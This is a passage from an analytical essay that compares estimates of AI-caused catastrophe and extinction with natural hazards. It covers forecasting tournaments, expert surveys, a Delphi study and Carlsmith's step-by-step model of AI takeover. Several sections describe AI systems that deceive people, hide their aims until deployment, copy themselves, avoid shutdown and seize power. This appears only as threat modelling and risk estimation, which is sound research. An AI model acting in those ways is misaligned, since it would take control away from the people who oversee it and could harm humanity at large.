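| Impact of an object about 30 metres across (devastation the size of a city) | 100 years | 63% |
| Supereruption | 15,000 years | 0.67% |
| Impact of an object about 300 metres across (devastation the size of a country) | 100,000 years | 0.1% |
| Impact of an object about 3 kilometres across (global devastation) | 10 million years | 0.001% |

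Astronomers can improve on long-run averages for asteroids by looking for the objects themselves. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an asteroid over 10 kilometres across has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in an average century. Astronomers believe they have found all four such asteroids in orbits near the Earth's, and none will hit in the next 100 years. Allowing for one they might have missed, Ord puts the chance for this century at no more than a hundredth of the average. Nobody can reduce the uncertainty about volcanoes this way, because no scientist has observed the build-up to a supereruption.

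Willis and colleagues give no probability for an AI catastrophe. They call its likelihood "deeply uncertain" and say there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of it. They still list human disempowerment and the worsening of other risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, among the possible consequences. For nuclear war, they do report other people's estimates, which range from negligible to over 80% for this century.

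RAND's researchers and Ord agree that the evidence about AI is thin but disagree about whether to publish a number anyway. Ord thought it almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks without giving numbers, because a reader told that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether he means one in ten or one in a million. The RAND researchers had to advise officials, who might give a number in a government assessment more weight than its evidence deserved. They recommend that governments plan for the hazards with adequate evidence and fund research on the others.

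Ord and the statute also use "existential" differently. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the statute's definition of existential risk, which covers only outcomes that would result in human extinction and so excludes the takeover with survivors that Ord describes.

### From eruption to extinction

RAND puts the rate of supereruptions at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 0.67% a century. Ord's estimate of 0.01% a century is 67 times lower because it is for an existential catastrophe caused by a supereruption. He puts the chance of the eruption itself at 1 in 200 a century, close to RAND's figure. Dividing his estimate for the catastrophe by either figure for the eruption gives an escalation probability of 1.5% to 2%.

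There are good reasons for the risk of human extinction from a supereruption to be low. A supereruption would do most of its damage by throwing particles into the stratosphere, where they would cool the planet and shorten the growing season. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would end the species only if it reached people scattered over the globe, it left any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and people's attempts to respond failed.

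The biggest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, doesn't seem to have come close to wiping out humanity, though some researchers once thought it had. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most other great apes also show no sign of a population crash at the time.

The survival record also limits the escalation probability. At RAND's rate, about 13 supereruptions have occurred in the 200,000 years of modern humans, and about 130 in the 2 million years of the genus *Homo*. If each had a 16% chance of killing everyone, humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving all 13. A 1.7% chance per eruption would give the same 10% chance of surviving all 130. So Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes is about as high as the longer record comfortably allows, and the true risk could be much lower.

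(Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worry that one estimate of the interval between supereruptions, 17,000 years, implies a rate above their loosest limit. In fact 1 in 17,000 is 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, slightly below the limit of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵. It is above their stricter limits, but as they explain, that would be a problem only if every such eruption caused extinction.)

Nobody can do this calculation for AI. There has never been an AI disaster on the scale of a supereruption, so the escalation probability for AI has to be estimated by argument.

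### A limit beside a guess

The claim that AI is 1,000 times as dangerous as nature comes from dividing one person's judgement of AI risk by a figure for natural risk that is close to a limit drawn from fossils. A sceptic can object that the two numbers shouldn't be compared. The sceptic would put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an unprecedented catastrophe, and would keep the probability very low until there is good evidence.

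When his interviewers raised a version of this objection, Ord replied that a sceptical starting point may help science guard against false positives and bias, but that a rational person should start from a realistic probability. If many AI researchers expect machines to overtake humans this century, he sees no reason to begin by assuming that humans would almost certainly stay in charge. He would start somewhere between 5% and 95%.

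Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, answered that this could justify worrying about everything, since people are most uncertain about dangers they haven't thought of. Ord largely accepted the point. He said he would be much less concerned about AI without two specific arguments. One is that humans owe their power over other species to something like intelligence, and the other is that a system pursuing a goal could have reasons to deceive people and take control from them.

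Ord's reply is a good argument against setting the risk from AI near zero by default. It gives much weaker support for an estimate of 10%, because "somewhere between 5% and 95%" is also only a starting point. He admits that an estimate of 2% would not be far from his own, and that estimates this uncertain could change the most with a little more evidence.

However, AI would still rank above natural hazards if Ord's 10% estimate were 100 times too high, though only by a factor of ten. The two risks would be equal if AI's were 1 in 10,000. If there is a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than themselves this century, the chance of then losing control would have to be 1 in 5,000. Someone who accepts that 50% and ranks AI below nature must be more than 99.98% confident that humans would keep control, and it's hard to see what could justify that confidence when the evidence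 is so thin.

But even that comparison covers different outcomes, because the survival record limits the chance of extinction, while Ord's AI figure includes takeovers that people survive. A natural disaster could also end humanity's prospects without killing everyone, if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. The survival of hunter-gatherers for 200,000 years is no evidence against that, because they had no civilisation to lose. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the 50 centuries since the first cities and writing support a limit no tighter than about 2% a century. He takes some comfort from civilisation having arisen independently more than five times, which suggests it could do so again.

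A fair comparison would use the same outcome for AI and natural hazards. If that outcome is extinction alone, the AI figure should be below 10%. If it is existential catastrophe in general, the record does not show that the natural risk is as low as about 0.01%. In both cases, the factor of 1,000 is less certain than the table suggests.

### Lower thresholds reverse the ranking

Natural hazards have killed far more people than any AI accident on record. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed about 230,000 people, and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria killed more than 50,000. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed some 50 to 110 million people, or 3–6% of the world's population. Covid-19 killed more than 25 million by the figure Ord uses, though he notes that credible investigations are about evenly split over whether it escaped from a laboratory. Records of AI deaths are probably incomplete,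 since a mistaken diagnosis is easier to miss than an earthquake, but they would have to omit an enormous number of deaths to change this ranking.

The same is true of the future, at least for disasters that kill a thousand people, which natural hazards cause in most years. A million deaths is still a low threshold for nature, since the 1918 influenza pandemic exceeded it. Even if Ord's 10% estimate were right and every takeover killed at least a million people, AI would be less likely than nature to cause a disaster of that size this century, unless AI disasters short of a takeover added a great deal to that 10%.

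If AI is the greater extinction risk, its ranking against natural hazards must change somewhere between a million deaths and extinction. The history of disease gives a rough idea of where. The Black Death killed 25–50% of Europeans in the 14th century. Europe had perhaps a fifth of the world's people, so the deaths there alone came to 5–10% of humanity. Diseases that Europeans later carried to the Americas may have killed as much as 90% of the local population. One or two natural disasters of this size in 700 years would imply a 13–25% chance of one per century.

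That is a little above Ord's figure for AI. On his estimate, AI would be a greater risk than nature only for disasters that kill about a tenth of humanity or more. If the chance of an AI takeover were 0.1%, that threshold would be higher. Two events are a poor basis for a rate, especially because medicine has since improved and travel has become much faster. Still, whether AI or nature ranks as the greater risk could easily depend on whether the scale begins at 50 casualties, as California's does, or at a tenth of humanity.

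Expected deaths from natural hazards also come mostly from disasters that humanity survives. Ord puts the chance of a natural existential catastrophe, excluding pandemics, at 1 in 10,000 a century. If every such catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, expected deaths would be 800,000 a century, or 1.6 million with natural pandemics included. The tsunami and the earthquake together killed 280,000 people within two decades, and a single pandemic like that of 1918 would kill at least 30 times the larger figure.

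For supereruptions alone, it is less certain whether extinction or survivable eruptions account for more expected deaths, because nobody knows how many people a typical supereruption would kill. Extinction contributes 800,000 expected deaths to the century's total. Eruptions that humanity survives would contribute more if they killed over 120 million people on average, or 1.5% of the world's population. A few bad harvests worldwide could plausibly kill that many.

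These results depend on Ord's low estimates. At the highest upper limit from the survival record, 0.69% a century, natural extinction would account for 55 million expected deaths, about as many as one pandemic like that of 1918. Extinction would also dominate for anyone who treats it as 100 times worse because of the future generations lost, since the 1.6 million expected deaths would then count as 160 million.

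AI can also rank above natural hazards in expected deaths, even though natural disasters are much more common. A 0.7% chance of AI extinction this century would mean about 56 million expected deaths, roughly the low-end estimate of the 1918 pandemic's toll. Earthquake and epidemic records can show how often natural disasters kill that many people, but not whether the chance of AI extinction is above or below 0.7%.

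## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Most published figures for the chance of AI extinction come from asking people for their estimates, because no record of past disasters can provide one. Surveys usually cover a single outcome, but forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated both the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity and the chance that it would kill nearly everyone. Comparing the two answers shows roughly how often they expected an AI disaster of at least the smaller size to end in extinction.

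### The 2022 tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about half of the tournament's 169 participants were experts in fields that bear on existential risk. The rest were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. From June to October 2022 they worked through 59 questions, first alone and then in teams. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations as well as for accuracy.

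Rewarding accuracy is hard when a question runs to 2100. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find. (If the outcome is extinction, there is also nobody left to collect the prize.)

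For questions that ran past 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The organisers hoped that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting the event itself. Some evidence supports this over short periods, but nobody has been able to test it over decades.

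In the AI questions, a catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans, or some 800 million people, within a five-year period. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced it to fewer than 5,000 people. The median forecasts of the AI experts and the superforecasters are below, along with the share of catastrophes that would be extinctions, as implied by those medians.

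| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| *Implied share, 2030* | *6%* | *1%* |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| *Implied share, 2100* | *25%* | *18%* |

The experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 almost six times the probability that the superforecasters did, and extinction about eight times. But the experts' estimates implied a 25% chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' implied 18%, so both groups expected humanity to survive most such disasters. They disagreed much more about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people than about how likely such a disaster was to cause extinction.

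The teams' written arguments help explain this. Many were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time, whether it would be misaligned, and whether people would give it control of critical systems. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will arrive this century should lower their estimates of both catastrophe and extinction, which leaves the ratio between them about the same.

Other arguments applied mainly to extinction. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the extinction threshold. Another thought an AI system at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Even so, superforecasters as a group put the escalation probability at nearly one in five.

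The shares for 2030 are much lower, perhaps because a disaster that soon would have to come from weaker systems. They are also much less reliable, because few people can tell by introspection whether a probability is one in a million (0.0001%) or one in a hundred thousand.

### Nuclear war first, or AI first

The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but they rated extinction from AI roughly ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Their figures imply that only one or two in a hundred nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18 in a hundred AI catastrophes.

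They put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at roughly ten times the risk from non-human causes such as asteroids, and the risk from AI at about 100 times. In Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe, the risk from AI is 1,000 times the risk from natural causes.

Superforecasters' answers about money were more complicated than their catastrophe figures, which suggest that they worried more about nuclear weapons than about AI. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks. They may have thought that AI was the more neglected problem in 2022, even if it did not deserve the most money overall.

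### What a ratio of medians can hide

The escalation figures of 25% and 18% come from dividing one median by another, and nobody in the tournament necessarily believed either of them. Imagine three forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Escalation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.8% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 16% | 80% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **1.8%** | **80%** |

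Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 18%, the same as for the superforecasters. Yet two of the three people think an AI catastrophe would probably kill everyone, and the third thinks it almost certainly wouldn't. The median for catastrophe is B's estimate and the median for extinction is A's, so the ratio combines estimates from two people who disagree. Calculating the ratio for each person first would avoid this.

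Some outcomes would also count as extinction but not as catastrophe. If people gradually stopped having children in a world run by machines, the population could fall below 5,000 without a tenth of people dying within any five-year period. Such cases probably account for a small part of the 3% and 0.38% extinction estimates, but they slightly raise the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk.

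A takeover in which most people survive but lose power counts as neither extinction nor catastrophe. Participants who thought that outcome likely could not record it, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is not their estimate of the risk of AI takeover.

### Anchoring and the spread of answers

People's estimates of tiny probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a companion survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples of probabilities. One or both of these changes lowered the median by a factor of about 750,000.

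The tournament's participants knew more than the public and had months to think, but they too saw figures that could anchor their estimates. Their background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, of which four were 5% and one was Ord's one in ten. The experts' median for extinction was 3%, suspiciously close to the 5% estimates. Some participants may have treated the listed estimates as the top of the respectable range and been reluctant to go above it.

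The superforecasters had the same list and ended up at 0.38%, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. But it could still have distorted the experts' escalation probability of 25%. Estimates such as Ord's include takeovers that people survive. If these estimates raised the experts' answers on extinction but not on catastrophe, 25% is too high.

The medians also hide how widely individuals disagreed. One participant reported giving AI extinction a 22% probability, while another recalled a teammate who thought humanity could not be wiped out unless God decided to end the world. A few people were plainly careless and gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A handful of answers like these doesn't change a median much.

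Median estimates of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 vary with who takes part. Among the 78 superforecasters who also completed the survey after the tournament, the median was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full group. Among the 21 experts who did, it was 2%, compared with 3%.

Who took part may explain some of the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which human extinction from AI is a prominent concern. The movement may have persuaded these experts, or people already worried about AI may have joined it. Either way, a more typical group of AI researchers might have given a lower median.

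The people with the best reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of experts gave lower estimates than experts as a whole. This may not mean that the true risk is low, because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they might know each other's opinions without knowing any more about AI.

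### What would change their minds

After months of argument, neither group had moved much towards the other. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results. The 22 participants included a "concerned" group of experts and a "skeptical" group of mainly superforecasters.

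The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 170, compared with a factor of eight between the tournament's medians, but the organisers had chosen these people because they disagreed.

The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and that ought to change someone's mind. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. Most of the disagreement was about matters that nobody expected to settle soon.

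The two groups gave much closer estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within 1,000 years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So people who thought an existential catastrophe unlikely this century could still see a substantial chance of a terrible outcome from AI. This question included less severe outcomes and also covered a longer period, so it is unclear which change brought the estimates closer.

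The tournament participants' answers suggest that timing matters a lot. In a survey after the tournament, they estimated the chance of human extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly.

| Chance of extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
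|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the top row but only a little more than twice theirs in the bottom row. Much of the disagreement about extinction this century may therefore have been about when AGI would arrive and how quickly its consequences would follow. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the conditional questions covered extinction from any cause, not just AI, and an extra century leaves more time for nuclear war and other causes.

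### How the forecasts have fared

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only some of their short-range forecasts have come due and can be checked.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

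Participants had estimated how well the best AI systems would do on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and the comprehension of long texts. They had also estimated when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The experts had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Across all four questions, the experts gave an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%.

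The spending forecasts had the same weakness. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run up to 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, may already have cost about $60 million to train.

This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' long-range figures, since many of them had argued that advanced AI was far off, but how much less is hard to say. If we take the conditional answers at face value, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 to about 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. The failed forecasts also concerned what AI systems can do. They did not test anyone's judgement about whether a capable system would attack people or how many would survive an attack, and the escalation probability depends mostly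 on those two questions.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plan to follow forecasts that come due by 2030, including some on disease outbreaks and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. Even a clear answer would be little help in judging the final step from catastrophe to extinction, because nobody will have had any practice at forecasting it.

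### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more AI researchers than took part in the tournament, but its best-known questions don't separate extinction from takeover with survivors. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey took place in 2023, and about 15% of those invited replied. Different random groups of respondents answered three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

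| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

A respondent who answered 5% might have been thinking mostly of extinction or almost entirely of a permanent loss of power. Subtracting the tournament experts' 3% from that figure would not give the chance of disempowerment alone, because the two groups were recruited differently and answered different questions.

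The combined question includes outcomes in which humanity survives but is powerless, which the tournament left out. It is useful to readers who accept Carlsmith's premise that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, but much less useful to readers who want to know how many people would die.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so the figures in the middle row should be no higher than those in the top row, but the middle row's median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome more believable. A median of 5% from such a survey could easily have been 10% with slightly different wording.

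The means are higher still because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities. For the general question, the mean is about three times the median. This difference matters when comparing the tournament with the largest recent survey of experts on AI harms, because one reports means and the other reports medians.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

That survey is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from 272 experts in 37 countries. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

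The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons, but estimated the severity of a risk only if they said they had relevant expertise, so each risk has between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the raters divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds further measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

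Under business as usual, the average probability of the top level, "catastrophic", was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives the figures for some of them.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

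Of the 24 risk categories, misalignment, which here includes AI systems seeking power, is the closest to takeover. "Lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably, is the closest to the invented blackout. The estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% in every category, even with mitigations.

Specialists in the Delphi study put the probability of a disaster they called catastrophic within five years at about one in six, counting only disasters caused by misaligned AI. The tournament's estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030, from any cause, were 0.35% among experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. The Delphi estimate is about 50 times the experts' and 1,700 times the superforecasters'.

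Before concluding that expert opinion has changed completely since 2022, it is worth looking at what the Delphi panel was asked.

### A catastrophe worth $100 billion

Saeri and colleagues gave the panel a table that described each level for ten kinds of harm. A risk reaches the catastrophic level if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or any of several less measurable outcomes, such as "authoritarian lock-in" or a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, instructed experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a loss of $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies.

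The two numerical criteria, a million deaths and $100 billion, are far from equivalent. Regulators compare deaths with costs using the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. American agencies use roughly $13 million. At that rate, a million deaths are equivalent to $13 trillion, 130 times the financial criterion. Conversely, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths, and a disaster that killed that many people would be rated only "severe", one level down.

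The result depends on the dollar value assigned to a life. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equally bad values each life at $100,000. That is twice the $50,000 that Stix and colleagues took from Posner, and 1/200 of the $20 million implied by California's SB 53.

A hundred billion dollars is also less than a thousandth of the world's annual output. The researchers originally set the criterion at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some of the risks already did more damage than that each year. They asked the panel how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", without specifying that the harm had to come from a single event. At least one expert seems to have added up the damage from many small events. Writing about discrimination by AI systems, this expert doubted that mitigations could keep losses below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion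 over five years.

The infrastructure criterion may be even easier to meet. It defines the catastrophic level as "continental to global" collapse, but its example is several countries without power. Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025. If an AI system had caused that blackout, an expert who went by the example could have called it catastrophic, even though the death toll was tiny by the standards of the physical-harm column.

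The estimates for some categories make more sense if a catastrophe can be something other than mass deaths. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from false information that AI systems spread by accident at 12.8%. An expert could much more easily believe that such information could cost $100 billion or destroy public trust than that it would kill a million people by 2030.

### How much the threshold explains

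The tournament's threshold for catastrophe is 800 million deaths. That is 800 times the Delphi criterion for deaths and, if each life is valued at $13 million, about 100,000 times the financial criterion. The difference in definitions must therefore account for some of the gap between the estimates. How much it accounts for depends on how fast the probability falls as the harm increases.

For the threshold to explain the whole gap, the probability would have to fall by some factor with each tenfold increase in harm. The next table shows that factor, using the Delphi figure for misalignment.

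| What the Delphi panel had in mind | To match the tournament's experts | To match the superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | 4 times | 13 times |
| $100 billion in losses | 2 times | 4 times |

In the tournament, the forecasts for 2100 fell by a factor of 4 among experts and 5.6 among superforecasters when the threshold rose from 800 million deaths to nearly 8 billion, also a tenfold increase. The forecasts for 2030 fell by much more. If the probability falls at a similar rate at lower thresholds, the difference in thresholds alone could account for the entire gap between the Delphi panel and the tournament's experts. It could also account for the gap between the panel and the superforecasters if the panel was thinking mostly of money.

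That is only a rough upper limit on the threshold's share. Killing the last tenth of humanity may be much harder than going from a million deaths to ten million. If so, the probability would fall more slowly at lower death tolls, and the threshold would explain less.

Other differences must account for some of the gap. The Delphi figures are means and the tournament's are medians, and a few very worried experts can raise a mean considerably. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was three times the median. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the mean and median are likely to be furthest apart there.

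The answer format could also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put catastrophe at 20%. Someone asked for a single probability can more easily enter 0.1%.

The panel's respondents also differ from the tournament's. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists are AI risk specialists with no record of accurate forecasting, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that each expert judged only the risks closest to their own work. The panel also answered three years later, after much faster progress than the tournament's forecasters had expected. These differences would tend to raise the panel's estimates relative to the tournament's, but its shorter forecast period would tend to lower them, since "by 2030" was about eight years away for the tournament and only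 five for the panel.

The panel could also count harms that the tournament excluded. For example, an AI takeover that abolished everyone's rights would be catastrophic on the Delphi scale even if it killed no one. Some experts may have assigned points to such outcomes when they rated misalignment, but the published averages don't show how many.

Saeri and colleagues say their results are difficult to compare with the tournament's because their definition is more lenient, and they don't present their figures as contradicting it. They consider their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, and cite a Metaculus question about an AI disaster that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That question's financial threshold is closer to the Delphi scale, but its death threshold is 1,000 times lower, so agreement with it is no evidence about disasters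 that kill millions.

### Reading the Delphi figures

Adding the 24 risks together would be a mistake. If the 18 risks at 10% or more were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. In *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), MIT Sloan's press release for the study, the researchers warn against such calculations because the categories overlap. For example, if an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon, that event could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

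Readers also can't calculate an escalation probability from the figures, because the open-ended top level covers everything from $100 billion in losses to an "existential threat to humanity".

In the press release, Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, compares the results with nuclear power and aviation, where he says people would find a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable. This is certainly true of a 10% chance of a million deaths. But the experts gave a single probability covering both deaths and financial losses, and regulators in those industries would want to know how much of the 10% came from each.

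## Step-by-step models of takeover

The surveys asked experts for the probability of an outcome without specifying how it might happen. A step-by-step model divides the path to that outcome into steps. The forecaster estimates the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the estimates. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith first made public in April 2021, does this for AI takeover. One of its steps is a trillion-dollar disaster, so its estimates also give a probability for AI disasters that stop short of an existential catastrophe.

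### Carlsmith's six premises

The model concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at something that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. In this model, a system is "misaligned" if it would seek power in ways nobody intended, in situations it will actually meet.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
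|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some misaligned systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
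| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for the fifth premise is the chance of permanent disempowerment if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The overall chance of disempowerment as of 2021 is the 5.4% in the last column.

Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40% because he doubted that many systems would be both misaligned and tempting to use. He expected tests to reveal many problems, and he expected companies to avoid systems they couldn't trust because they feared regulation or liability. A system might hide its aims until people deployed it, but he considered this a fairly specific behaviour and wasn't sure how common it would be.

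Even if the first three premises are true, he gives a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar damage never happens, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and people to respond to them. Nuclear accidents, for instance, helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power. A small AI disaster could therefore make a larger one less likely. Such warnings would help less if AI abilities grew very quickly, or if misaligned systems behaved well for years to avoid being detected too early.

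Carlsmith gives the fifth premise 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the end of human power, although a world that had let things go that far would already be in a dire state. He compares power-seeking systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup as they would.

### The disaster that stops short

The first four premises have a combined probability of 13.5%, and all six have a combined probability of 5.1%. The difference, 8.4%, is the probability that misaligned AI causes a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070 but not an existential catastrophe. In 8.1 of those 8.4 percentage points, humans are not permanently disempowered. In the other 0.3, humans are permanently disempowered, but the result isn't bad enough to count as existential.

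On these figures, a trillion-dollar disaster has a 38% chance (40% × 95%) of becoming an existential catastrophe. The medians from the 2022 tournament implied that a disaster killing 800 million people had a 25% chance of escalating according to experts, and 18% according to superforecasters. It may seem odd that the smaller disaster is more likely to escalate, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

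One reason is that Carlsmith's endpoint includes takeovers that people survive. Another is that his fourth premise implies not only a trillion dollars of damage but also that people have built capable systems that seek power, put them to use, and failed to respond adequately to earlier warnings.

The 8.4% estimate leaves out many large AI disasters. It doesn't cover accidents in which no system seeks power, such as the invented January blackout, or misuse, because Carlsmith excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people power. It also leaves out disasters that cost less than a trillion dollars, which would include almost every disaster that meets California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If the model's other numbers are right, the chance of an AI disaster of any kind that humanity survives must be higher than 8.4%, and could be several times higher.

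The figure also covers very different kinds of disaster. Because the damage is added together, a thousand separate billion-dollar thefts would qualify, as would a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge. Some cases may not be recoverable. Carlsmith considers the possibility that humans fail to remove a misaligned system, perhaps because it has made too many copies of itself, and end up sharing power with it. That would count as stopping short of takeover, though he doubts the arrangement would be stable. A takeover in 2075 would come too late to be counted in the model.

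In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to over 10% without giving new figures for the premises, so the change doesn't show whether he also became more worried about lesser disasters. If the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster escalates to takeover stayed at 38%, a total of 10% would imply a 26% chance of such a disaster, and the chance of one that stops short of takeover would have doubled to 16%. If the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster instead stayed at 13.5%, the chance of escalation would have risen to 74%, and the chance of a disaster that stops short would have fallen to 3.5%.

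### Where forecasters disagree

A dozen people reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nine of the reviewers gave a probability for every premise, so their estimates can be split in the same way as Carlsmith's.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, then put the premises to superforecasters, with funding from Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer. The forecasters worked alone at first and later questioned one another's views on a shared platform. Their final medians, from May 2023, appear in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a post by Carlsmith:

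| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
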